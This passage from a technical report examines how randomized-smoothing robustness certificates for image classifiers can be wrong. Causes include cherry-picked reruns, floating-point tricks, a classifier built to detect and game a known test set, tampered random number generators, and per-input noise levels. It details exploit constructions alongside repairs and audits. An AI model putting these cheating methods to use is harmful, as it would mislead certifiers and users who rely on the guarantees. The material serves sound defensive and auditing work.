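Suppose a developer runs CERTIFY 100 times on one image and publishes the largest radius. Each run overstates p_A with probability up to 0.001, so the probability that the published result overstates it can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 runs, this limit rises to 63%. For the report's example image, the largest radius from 100 runs is typically only 0.014 above the average. The certificate still lists α = 0.001, and a reader cannot tell from it that there were 99 other runs.

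Trying several noise levels or several versions of the network and keeping the best result can also raise the failure probability above α. A developer who plans ten attempts can run each at α/10 and keep whichever result they like, as long as they report the f and σ that produced it.

Watching the count and stopping when it looks good is a less obvious form of rerunning. CERTIFY's guarantee assumes that the developer fixed the number of samples in advance. If they recompute the bound after every 1,000 votes and stop once it reaches a target, they have up to 100 chances to be lucky. This raises the failure probability above 0.001, though it stays below the 0.1 that 100 separate tests could reach, because successive checks share most of their votes. Voráček also describes the opposite case, in which the bound falls just short after 100,000 samples and the developer wants to draw more. The first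 test has already used all of α, so no valid second test remains.

Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence, which gives a bound after every sample and limits the probability that any of these bounds is wrong. One way to build it is to update the bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and to allow that update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues. The update at 131,072 samples is allowed a failure probability of about 0.000003, which reduces the radius in the running example by less than 1%.

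The other construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value p, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the successive votes at odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. The procedure discards p if the gambler's wealth reaches 1,000 units, and the remaining values form the interval. A gambler in a fair game has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching that wealth, so the chance that the procedure ever discards the true probability is also at most one in 1,000. The developer can therefore stop at any time.

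Early stopping saves the most samples when the question is whether an image is robust at a radius chosen beforehand. On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 531 samples on average for a radius of 0.5 and 2,169 for a radius of 1.25. An earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four sample sizes and gives each a quarter of α, needed 1,976 and 3,593 for the same radii. The usual fixed sample size is 100,000. Stopping early shows only whether the image passes at the chosen radius, so a developer who wants the largest possible radius still has to keep sampling.

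### What repeated queries give an attacker

PREDICT has its own α, which applies to each query, and an attacker chooses how many queries to send. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest where the two leading classes are almost tied, which can happen at the edge of the certified radius. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT then returns the wrong class in about 0.04% of queries and abstains in nearly all the others. An attacker who submits the same altered input 1,000 times has about a 35% chance of getting the wrong class at least once. That may be enough for malware that has to pass a filter only once.

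Well inside the radius, repeating a query is very unlikely to produce a different label. At a distance of 1.0 from the image in the running example, at least 61% of noisy copies still receive the label A. Even if all the other copies receive the same label, the test returns that label only about once in 70 million queries.

Automatic retries are riskier. If a system reruns PREDICT after every abstention until it gets a label, then near a tie it returns the wrong class almost half the time, because both classes are about equally likely to pass the test first. The α of each call no longer limits the error of the whole system. If the operator caps the number of retries, the system's error probability is at most α times the number of calls allowed. Lowering α also helps, but PREDICT then abstains more often, because at an α of one in a million a class needs 75 of 100 votes instead of 67.

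### The price of a smaller α

Hu and colleagues, who developed the LipNeXt networks, argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical applications because its certificates can be false. They accept that existing methods usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but say that such applications need absolute guarantees. They add that lowering the failure probability requires significantly more noisy copies.

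| α | Radius from 99,000 of 100,000 votes | Ceiling with 100,000 samples | Samples needed to keep a radius of 1.145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.145 | 1.91 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.138 | 1.84 | 190,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.133 | 1.80 | 280,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.128 | 1.77 | 370,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.122 | 1.73 | 510,000 |

The last column assumes that the share of votes stays at 99%. Keeping the same radius does take more copies, as Hu and colleagues say, but about five times as many make the failure probability a billion times smaller. A developer who accepts a radius 2% shorter needs no extra copies. Both changes are small compared with the drop in failure probability because the margin for sampling error depends on the logarithm of 1/α. For a fixed number of copies, the margin grows with the square root of that logarithm, or with the logarithm itself near the ceiling. When Cohen and colleagues varied α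 on ImageNet, their certified accuracy changed little.

The table also shows how much a false certificate is likely to overstate the radius. If the true p_A corresponded to a radius of 1.133, CERTIFY would count 99,000 or more votes only once in ten million runs. So when the certificate for 1.145 is false, the stated radius is almost certainly too large by about 1% or less, and any perturbation within that radius that changes the prediction is nearly as long as the radius itself.

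The objection is right that α never reaches zero, whereas a Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling. But at α = 10⁻¹², a developer could certify a million images with at most a one-in-a-million chance that sampling produces any false certificates. At that level, a bug in the code is a more likely cause of failure. Avoiding sampling can also mean lower accuracy. The LipNeXt network with the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 labels only 41.0% of clean images correctly. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5 labels 57% correctly and also certifies more images at that radius. The objection is a good reason to ask for an α well below 0.001 in security work, but a weak reason to reject smoothing.

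### Pointwise and marginal guarantees

CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise. It averages only over the noise, so it holds separately for every input, including rare ones and ones an attacker has chosen. Some faster methods offer a marginal guarantee, which also averages over inputs, and the two can look alike when written down. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also uses α, but for its 5% limit on false approvals, which are inputs that its one-pass test approves even though their label has changed. It uses δ for the failure probability of the underlying smoothing procedure, which it sets to 0.001.

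The experiments tested the method on 2,048 ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, with a ResNet-50 and with a vision transformer that first removes noise from the image.

| Network | Radius | Certified by full smoothing | Approved by the one-pass test | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
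| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| Vision transformer | 0 | 91.8% | 95.0% | 5.8% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 58.6% | 1.8% |
| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 68.4% | 37.5% | 0.3% |

At a radius of 0.75, full smoothing still certified 45.5% of the images with the ResNet and 59.8% with the transformer. The paper lists no result for the standard one-pass test at this radius. A version that samples more heavily during calibration but still decides on one pass approved 21.5% of the images with the transformer at a calibration budget of 5,000 noisy copies, and 38.9% at 20,000. The test can also serve as a filter, with full smoothing applied only to the images it rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination certified 72.4% of the images with the ResNet and used 829 passes per image on average, while full smoothing takes 2,000. The guarantee is still marginal, because the images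 that the test approves never undergo full smoothing.

One entry in the table, 5.8%, is above the 5% limit. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration images. An operator has only one calibration set at a time, and the result for that set can exceed the limit.

The 5% is also a share of all inputs, while a user sees only the approved ones. The ResNet test approved 29% of the images at a radius of 0.50. If false approvals made up 5% of all images, they would make up 17% of the approved images, although the measured rate of false approvals was far lower.

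Because the limit applies to an average, the rate of false approvals in a particular class can exceed it. In a balanced stream of ImageNet images, the test could falsely approve every image from 50 of the 1,000 classes and still meet the limit. The paper acknowledges that the risk can exceed α in rare classes, and that the guarantee depends on future clean inputs coming from the same distribution as the calibration images. It recommends the method for work that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

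Repeated queries also weaken a marginal guarantee. The test draws fresh noise for each query, so if an altered image has a 10% chance of approval, an attacker who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it approved at least once.

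## Checking for floating-point errors

The theorem behind CERTIFY assumes exact real numbers, but computers round nearly every number they store. The noisy copies that f labels therefore differ slightly from the ones in the proof. This hardly matters for an honestly trained network, but a developer who builds f to exploit the rounding can obtain a large certified radius for an image that has an adversarial example close by. The failure probability α covers only sampling error, not rounding error.

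### How computers round

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of digits and a power of two. The common 32-bit format, single precision, has 23 binary digits after the point. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.00000006 just below 1, but it is 2 just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), so adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to show that a result can depend on the format, since double precision (64 bits) gives the correct answer, 1.

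Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, use an 8-bit format with four binary digits after the point to show how rounding affects smoothing. In this format, numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.125 apart, those between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart, and those between 8 and 16 are 0.5 apart. Adding noise of 4.5 or 4.75 to 6.5 gives 11 in both cases, because the format has no 11.25 and rounds it to 11. A noisy value of 2.125 cannot have come from 6.5, even though the format includes 2.125. That would take noise of −4.375, and the nearest available values, −4.5 and −4.25, give 2 and 2.25.

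### A one-line function with a false certificate

Voráček and Hein turned this observation into a base classifier. Its input is a single pixel value x. It returns 1 if

(x − 210/255) + 210/255 = x

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. On a computer, it holds for almost every x that comes from adding noise to 210/255, as follows from a result that Reiser and Knuth published in 1975, but it fails for many other values. The 8-bit format shows why, with 6.5 in place of 210/255. Starting from 2.25, the subtraction gives −4.25 and the addition restores 2.25. Starting from 2.125, the subtraction should give −4.375, which the computer rounds to −4.5, and the addition then gives 2.

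Their script certifies this function around 210/255, which is about 0.82:

1. It sets σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, as in the running certificate.
2. It defines f as above.
3. It draws 100,000 noise values from a normal distribution.
4. It adds each noise value to 0 and applies f, which returns 1 for 46% of the results. So g returns 0 at the input 0.
5. It adds the same noise values to 210/255, and f returns 1 for practically all of the results.
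6. It subtracts 0.006 from this share to allow for sampling error, which leaves a lower bound of about 0.994.
7. It computes the radius, 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.994) = 1.26.

The allowance in step 6 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler and looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound. Clopper–Pearson would have given a radius of 1.9.

The certificate is false. A radius of 1.26 around 0.82 covers every pixel value from 0 to 1, so g should return 1 for all of them, but it returns 0 for a black pixel, which is 0.82 away. Sampling error did not cause this, because the function returns 1 on nearly all noisy copies of 210/255. Another run with fresh noise would produce the same false certificate, and so would a run with a much smaller α.

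The 46% in step 4 arises because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. Noise added to 0 keeps all its digits, so a result near 0.1 can end in very fine digits. Reaching a result near 0.1 from 0.82 requires noise of about −0.72, and numbers of that size have coarser last digits. The function returns 0 when x has digits too fine to have come from 0.82.

### From one pixel to 1,000 images

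For a chosen CIFAR-10 image a, Voráček and Hein define a function that applies the same test to every pixel value and returns 1 only if all 3,072 values of the input pass the test for the corresponding values of a. At σ = 1 with 100,000 noisy copies, CERTIFY returns the maximum radius of 3.81 for a. They raised 512 randomly chosen values in each CIFAR-10 test image by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file. This moves the image by less than 0.09, but with high probability at most 20% of its noisy copies still passed.

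A similar function can store many images and return 1 if the input passes the test for any of them. A standard network of linear layers and ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero) can compute this function, so the trick does not require an unusual design.

Voráček and Hein used two such functions to build a classifier. They divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and stored the first 500 test images from each group. An input that matches a stored image gets the label of that image's group. The label of any other input depends only on whether its first pixel value is above 127/255.

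At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, this classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% on the 1,000 images at a radius of 3. But every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1, and almost the same perturbation works for all of them. It lowers every value except the first by 1/255, so that the noisy copies no longer match a stored image. It also moves the first value up or down by 240/255, which is enough to decide the vote. The perturbation's length is 0.97. It may push the first value outside the range from 0 to 1, but the theorem covers such points too. Voráček and Hein considered 100 noisy copies per image enough for this demonstration, but a formal certificate for a radius of 3 needs 99,900 matching votes out of 100,000.

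### Why the votes stop being informative

The theorem relies on heavy overlap between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives this overlap as the reason the guarantee holds for any network.

Rounding can almost eliminate the overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of a neighbouring image. The loss is small for a single pixel value. At σ = 1, Voráček and Hein could take any value of at least 5/255 and find another within 2/255 that could have produced fewer than 99% of the first value's noisy versions. But a noisy copy of an image could have come from a neighbour only if every one of its values could have. If half the values in a CIFAR-10 image are at least 5/255, changing them all in this way gives a neighbour that could have produced a given noisy copy with probability at most 0.99^1,536, or about one in five million. Among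 100,000 noisy copies, there is only about a 2% chance that even one could have come from that neighbour. Unless we know something about f, its votes at x therefore give almost no information about g at that neighbour.

Researchers in differential privacy had already met a similar problem. As Voráček and Hein recount, Mironov showed in 2012 that the last digits of noisy numbers can leak information the noise should hide.

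### Cheating on a known test set

Voráček and Hein describe how a company could exploit this. Suppose a certification body measures certified robustness on a test set that the company knows in advance or obtained through a leak. The company stores the test images in a malicious classifier like the one above and combines it with an ordinary network. Away from the stored images, the malicious classifier's votes split roughly evenly, so a lopsided vote indicates a test image. The combined system uses the malicious classifier when one label gets more than 90% of its votes, and the ordinary network otherwise. It has large certified radii on the test set and behaves like the ordinary network elsewhere. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected laboratory tests and faked lower emissions.

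The company has to store the images beforehand, so a certification body could defeat this version of the trick by testing on images the company has never seen. If the body has to use a public test set, it needs a procedure that is immune to rounding. It should also make sure that f keeps no memory of earlier calls, because the theorem requires each answer to be independent of the previous ones. For example, a function that returned 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on could obtain false certificates.

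### Sampling the rounded noise directly

Subtracting a small margin from the radius would not solve the problem, because the one-pixel certificate overstates the radius by more than 0.4 and the CIFAR-10 certificates overstate it by more than 2.

Rounding every noisy copy to a coarse grid, for example in steps of 0.01, comes closer because it removes the fine digits before f labels the copy. But if a value lies almost halfway between two steps, a tiny error can still change which step it rounds to. Voráček and Hein estimate that in single precision this affects about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy ImageNet images. The certifier could count those copies as votes against the label. The problem remains in half precision (16 bits), where rounding errors are about ten thousand times larger. The library functions that generate normal noise also introduce rounding errors.

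Their solution avoids adding real-valued noise. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so they define a new base classifier that rounds a noisy image to whole numbers and then runs the network. Rounded noise can take only a limited number of values, and the probability of each is the area under the bell curve over the interval that rounds to it. The program calculates these probabilities once, using exact arithmetic, which takes a few minutes. To draw a noise value, it generates a random 64-bit whole number and looks up the corresponding interval. It then adds that interval's whole number to the pixel value, which involves no rounding.

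64-bit numbers cannot represent the boundaries between the intervals exactly, so it can be doubtful which interval a value near a boundary belongs to. Voráček and Hein calculate that the chance of even one such value in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image is below 0.000004. The program can detect a doubtful value and count the copy containing it as a vote against the label.

With this change the theorem applies, because it holds for any f, including one that rounds its input first. The network still makes rounding errors in computing a label, but these don't affect the guarantee, because f's output is defined as whatever label the computer returns. The only remaining assumption is that the 64 bits come from fair coin flips. Ordinary random number generators only imitate fair coin flips, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) covers attacks on these generators.

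For the one-pixel function, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the black pixel. Voráček and Hein also compared the two procedures on ordinary networks that Salman and colleagues trained for smoothing, using 500 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for one network per dataset.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, repaired | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, repaired |
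|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 70.8% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 48.4% |
| 1.0 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| 1.5 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 27.0% | 26.8% |

Across all their CIFAR-10 results, the largest difference between the standard and repaired procedures was one percentage point, or five images, and in that case the repaired procedure certified more. This suggests that these networks' outputs do not depend on the last digits of their inputs. But Voráček and Hein point out that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the standard procedure is correct.

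The repair adds almost no time if the program reuses the same noise for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.82 seconds without the repair, 9.87 seconds with the repair and reused noise, and 31.7 seconds with the repair and fresh noise for each image. Each certificate is still valid on its own when noise is reused, but one bad draw can affect many images.

Inputs such as sensor readings may not come in fixed steps. A developer can round such an input to a fine grid, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the certified radius. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and steps of 0.001, this reduces the radius by less than 0.06.

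### Rounding errors in the radius itself

*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) studies a different error, in which rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one. The certificate then covers a thin shell where the label may change.

Linear classifiers are the clearest test because their exact radius is the distance to the boundary. The attack starts at the input and moves straight towards the boundary by the computed radius. It then searches thousands of neighbouring points, which differ only in their last digits, for one that has a different label but still counts as inside the radius.

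Jin and colleagues used two definitions of a perturbation "inside" the certified radius. Under the weak threat model, the perturbation's length, computed in ordinary floating point, must be at most the radius. The strong threat model applies the same limit to an upper bound on the exact length, so the attacker gains nothing from rounding in the length. Jin and colleagues attacked neural networks only under the weak model.

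| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Small network checked with β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Small network checked with a mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | not tested |

β-CROWN and the mixed-integer solver are programs that prove robustness by analysing the network, without sampling. The 50% for random classifiers fits a simple explanation that Jin and colleagues offer: rounding is about as likely to raise the computed radius as to lower it.

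Most of these violations have no practical importance. For example, one image of a digit, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925 and an adversarial perturbation of length 333.6087764918924. But Jin and colleagues produced rounding errors of around 1,000 in the radius by using input values in the billions and weights of a few billionths. Subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is therefore not a reliable fix.

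They recommend interval arithmetic instead. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, and reports the lower bound on the radius. With this method, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to 0% under both threat models. But interval arithmetic would not have prevented the false certificate for the one-pixel function, because the script computed that radius correctly from the votes. The harmful rounding happened earlier, when the script added the noise.

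### The disputed attack on smoothing

Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothing. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and certified up to 2,115 images at α = 0.001. For each image, they tried 1,000 altered versions within the certified radius and counted the attack as successful if the smoothed classifier gave any of them a different label.

| Noise level σ | Success with 100 noisy copies | Success with 10,000 noisy copies |
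|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these results and suspect that sampling error explains them. Jin and colleagues gave each altered image the most common label among its noisy copies. Unlike PREDICT, they did not test whether that label's lead could be due to chance. They also tried many candidates for each image, which made it more likely that at least one would get a wrong label by chance.

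Suppose 60% of an altered image's noisy copies still get the original label. A vote among 100 copies then goes against that label about 1.7% of the time, so about 17 out of 1,000 such images would look like successful attacks even though g returns the original label for all of them. With 10,000 copies per vote, this practically never happens.

The results fit this explanation. The success rate fell at every noise level as the number of copies rose, although rounding errors do not shrink with more copies. More copies also tend to give larger certified radii, which should have made the attack easier. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rates relate to the failure probability of smoothing. The 21.11% is therefore weak evidence that rounding breaks smoothing certificates. The one-pixel function is much stronger evidence, because a split of 46% to 54% among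 100,000 votes is far too uneven to be due to chance.

### Later work and current code

Rounding errors also affect other kinds of certificate. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used them to invalidate guarantees from programs that analyse the network directly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes published code that computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a network with tiny weights. A constant of 0 would mean the network's output never changes, so the code could certify any radius.

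In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a Lipschitz certifier that itself calculates without rounding. On three normally trained networks, rounding inside the network produced false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found none. Murray then added a large constant to every unit in one layer and cancelled it in the next, which has almost no effect in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors. The handwritten-digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. It refuted 7.9% for a CIFAR-10 network changed in the same way, so the main danger, as with smoothing, is a developer who wants to cheat.

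Correcting a Lipschitz certificate for floating-point errors can lower certified accuracy more than correcting a smoothing certificate does. Unlike a smoothing certificate, a Lipschitz certificate has to account for rounding inside the network. Murray's method lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.0% to between 17.0% and 27.5%, depending on how much the developer measures before deployment. On handwritten digits, it lowers certified accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

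Smoothing is still vulnerable if the network behaves differently on another computer. Szász and colleagues built networks whose output depends on the order or precision of a computer's calculations, so they behave normally on one system and maliciously on another. If a network gives different labels on the deployed hardware, it is a different f, which the certificate doesn't cover, so certification should use the same hardware, software and number format as deployment.

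The standard public code, by Cohen and colleagues, does not include the repair. As of March 2025, they had last updated it in May 2019, three years before the papers on rounding and smoothing. It draws normal noise in floating point and adds it to the image, as does the public code for at least one later method. Voráček and Hein have released a repaired version, made by changing two lines of an existing program and adding one class. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that certification software is still far from ready for practical use. It recommends following the example of OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy project that checks both its code and its proofs.

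A reader can tell which procedure produced a certificate from the line of code that makes the noisy copies. If that line adds floating-point noise to the image, the certificate relies on the honesty of whoever built f. That may be acceptable for a network the reader's own team trained, but for one from an outside supplier, the reader should ask for certification with the repaired procedure. With that procedure, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 in the running example would still give a radius of 1.145. The base classifier would now include the rounding step, so PREDICT has to use the same rounding and noise sampler.

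## Checking the random numbers and any shortcuts

Repairing the rounding still leaves other ways to issue a false certificate. CERTIFY's guarantee rests on four assumptions about how the developer runs it:

- The noisy copies are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution centred on the input.
- The base classifier f labels each copy without regard to the other copies.
- The noise level σ is the same at the input and at every point within the radius.
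- The bound on p_A comes from counting labels that f actually gave.

A developer can break any of these by accident or to save time. The output still looks the same, with a label, a radius and an α of 0.001.

### Independent noise

Cullen and colleagues include the first requirement in their definition of smoothing, which says that every noisy input is an independent draw from the same distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound depends on this because it counts each of the 100,000 votes as separate evidence. Suppose a program splits the noisy copies among 100 processes, and a bug starts them all from the same seed (the number that determines a generator's whole sequence). Every process then draws the same 1,000 noise arrays, so 99,000 votes out of 100,000 are equivalent to only 990 independent votes out of 1,000. The correct radius at σ = 0.5 is then about 0.99 instead of 1.145, and a unanimous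 vote supports a radius of only 1.23 instead of 1.91.

The noise also has to be independent of f. If the developer knows the seed, they can compute the noisy copies of x in advance and build an f that returns A on those points and B everywhere else. CERTIFY then returns A with a radius of 1.91, although g returns B everywhere, even at x. The certifier should draw the seed after the developer has fixed f.

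### Attacks on the random number generator

Most programs get their noise from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* studies an attacker who controls the generator but not the network or the images. The attack targets PCG64, the default generator in the Python library NumPy. To make one noise value, NumPy takes a 64-bit number from the generator. Eight bits choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice.

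One attack changes only the sign bit, which turns some or all negative values positive. Another shifts the eight slice bits, which pulls values towards zero. A third skews the position bits, so fewer values fall near zero. The experiment certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noisy copies each, and compared the radii with those from the unaltered generator. The shares below cover the images that received the same label with both generators.

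| Change to the generator | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bit, strongest setting | 28% of images | 81 |
| Sign bit, mildest setting | 9% | 18 |
| Slice bits, strongest setting | 26% | 41 |
| Slice bits, mildest setting | 7% | 6 |
| Position bits, strongest setting | 4% | 2 |

The sign change probably works because it weakens the noise. When every noise value is positive, pixel values rise by 0.2 on average, but the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.25 to 0.15. A network classifies a brighter picture more easily than a noisier one.

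The 81-fold increase is less alarming than it sounds, because the original radius for that image must have been below 0.01. No radius can exceed 0.80 with 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25. The share of images in the middle column is a better measure of the harm. When Cohen and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers, they found an adversarial example 17% of the time within 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% of the time within twice the radius.

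The paper reports that its attacks evade the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards agency, but this is true only for short samples. NIST expects a good generator to pass each test in at least 980 of 1,000 runs. With samples of a million bits, the mildest sign change passed the simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, in only 299 runs. However, the pass rate dropped significantly only above 100,000 bits, and NIST's recommended minimum for that test is 100. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether values follow a bell curve, detected every version of the sign change in samples of 5,000 noise values but missed the mildest change to the slice bits.

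An auditor can use far more data than that. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies takes 307 million noise values. At σ = 0.25, the average of that many unaltered values should lie within about 0.00004 of zero. Turning one in a thousand negative values positive would move the average by 0.0002. The standard deviation is an equally sensitive check for noise pulled towards zero. But an attacker who expects these two checks can preserve both figures, and the paper found no single test that reliably detects all of its attacks. Regenerating the noise from the seed on a trusted machine is safer, because any altered value will not match.

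The attacker needs access to the software library or the computer that supplies the noise. There is a precedent in cryptography. The US National Security Agency promoted a weakened random number generator, and the security company RSA then made it the default in its library.

### A base classifier with memory

Voráček and Hein's function that switches from 0 to 1 after a million calls breaks the second assumption. CERTIFY makes 100,100 calls per image, so the first nine images all receive class 0 with the maximum radius, 1.91 at σ = 0.5. The function switches during the tenth image, where 99,000 of the 100,000 votes still go to class 0. This happens to match the running certificate, so the radius is again 1.145. Every later image receives class 1 with a radius of 1.91, and so does the first image if the developer certifies it again. None of these certificates describes a smoothed classifier,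 because f has no fixed probability of returning 0.

Ordinary networks can acquire a memory by mistake. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales its values using averages over all the images the network is processing together. Developers normally freeze these averages after training. If they forget, the label of one noisy copy depends on the other copies in its batch. f can still use random numbers internally, as long as it draws new ones for each copy.

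To test for memory, an auditor can save a few thousand noisy copies and run them again in a different order, in batches of a different size and after a restart. A deterministic network should give the same labels, except in rare near-ties where rounding can change the label.

### Noise levels chosen for each input

To reduce the trade-off between accuracy and radius, several research groups tried to choose the σ that gives each input its largest radius. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that the resulting certificates are invalid.

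In their counterexample, inputs are points in a plane. The base classifier returns 1 within a distance of 1 from the origin and 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), more noise keeps giving a larger certified radius, because almost no noisy copy lands in the small circle. At σ = 20, only five or six copies in 100,000 land there, and the radius is about 71. The certified ball around (50, 0) therefore includes the origin. But the method chooses σ again for a query at the origin. Starting from 0.25, it finds that less noise gives a larger radius, and practically every copy stays inside the circle. It therefore returns 1 at the origin, although the certificate for (50, 0) guaranteed 0 there.

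Both calculations are correct for their own noise level. The smoothed classifier with σ = 20 returns 0 everywhere, including at the origin. The mistake is to apply its certificate to a system that uses a different σ for nearby queries.

Súkeník and colleagues apply this criticism to methods by Alfarra and colleagues (2020), Eiras and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2021). Alfarra and colleagues later acknowledged the problem and revised their method. It now reserves the ball around each certified input, gives every later input in that ball the same label, and shrinks new balls that would overlap an old one. This prevents contradictions, but the system must remember every input, and its answers depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An attacker could exploit the order, and two phones running the same classifier could label the same input differently. Súkeník and colleagues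 also point out that anyone could use this scheme to give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5, whatever the radius formula gives, because the images are so far apart that the balls would hardly ever overlap. A method by Wang and colleagues (2021), which divides the input space into regions with a constant σ in each, also depends on the order of the inputs.

A sound method can let σ vary with the input, but only very slowly. In high dimensions, σ can be inferred almost exactly from the length of the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1, while noise at σ = 0.47 has a length of about 26. If two inputs use these two values of σ, a worst-case base classifier can separate their noisy copies by distance alone and label them differently, however close together the inputs are.

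Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ can fall within the radius before certification becomes impossible. With p_A = 0.99, σ at a neighbouring point must be at least 92.4% of its original value for handwritten digits, 96.1% for CIFAR-10 and 99.5% for ImageNet. For an ImageNet photograph with the running example's σ of 0.5, certification is impossible if a neighbour within the radius uses a σ below about 0.4975. Staying above these limits does not guarantee a certificate, and the two values usually have to be much closer.

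Their own method caps how fast σ can change and computes the radius from the worst noise levels the cap allows. With a cap of about 1% per unit of distance, it certified more CIFAR-10 images at large radii than ordinary smoothing when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25. At 0.5 it generally did worse. The calculation was too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids the cap by also certifying the choice of σ. One smoothed model, with a fixed noise level, picks σ for the input and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed model classifies the input using the chosen σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The failure probabilities of the two stages add up, so if each is 0.001, the total is at most 0.002.

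*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also requires the same noise distribution at the certified input and the perturbed one, and argues that certification inherently depends on the clean input. When an attacker sends an altered input, the deployed system does not receive the clean one. A developer who tailors the noise to the clean input therefore has to explain how the system will use the same noise for the altered one.

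### Radii from predicted votes

In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a second network to predict the votes, so that they didn't have to run the original network 100,000 times per image. They ran ordinary sampling on CIFAR-10 training images, which took 180 to 190 hours, and trained the second network to output the share of votes for each class. To certify a new image, they multiply the predicted share by 100,000 and enter the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a count. They use 100 real noisy copies only to check the label. This method cut the time per image from 11.5 seconds to about 0.02 seconds.

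The formula then treats predicted votes as if they had been sampled. It allows for sampling error but not for errors in the prediction, so α = 0.001 no longer limits the probability of a false certificate. Compared with the radius from real sampling, the predicted radius was too large for 18.7% to 22.9% of the test images, depending on σ and the size of the second network. For those images, it was too large by an average of 27% to 37%. These figures cover only images for which both radii were at least 0.25.

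Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a radius larger than the sampled one can still be correct, since more samples would raise the sampled radius. But that could explain only a small part of the excess. At σ = 0.5, the average excess was between 0.16 and 0.21, while knowing p_A exactly would add only 0.018 to the radius in the running example. These certificates are unsupported but not necessarily false, because the smoothed classifier may be robust beyond the radius the theorem can prove. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a stronger mathematical basis.

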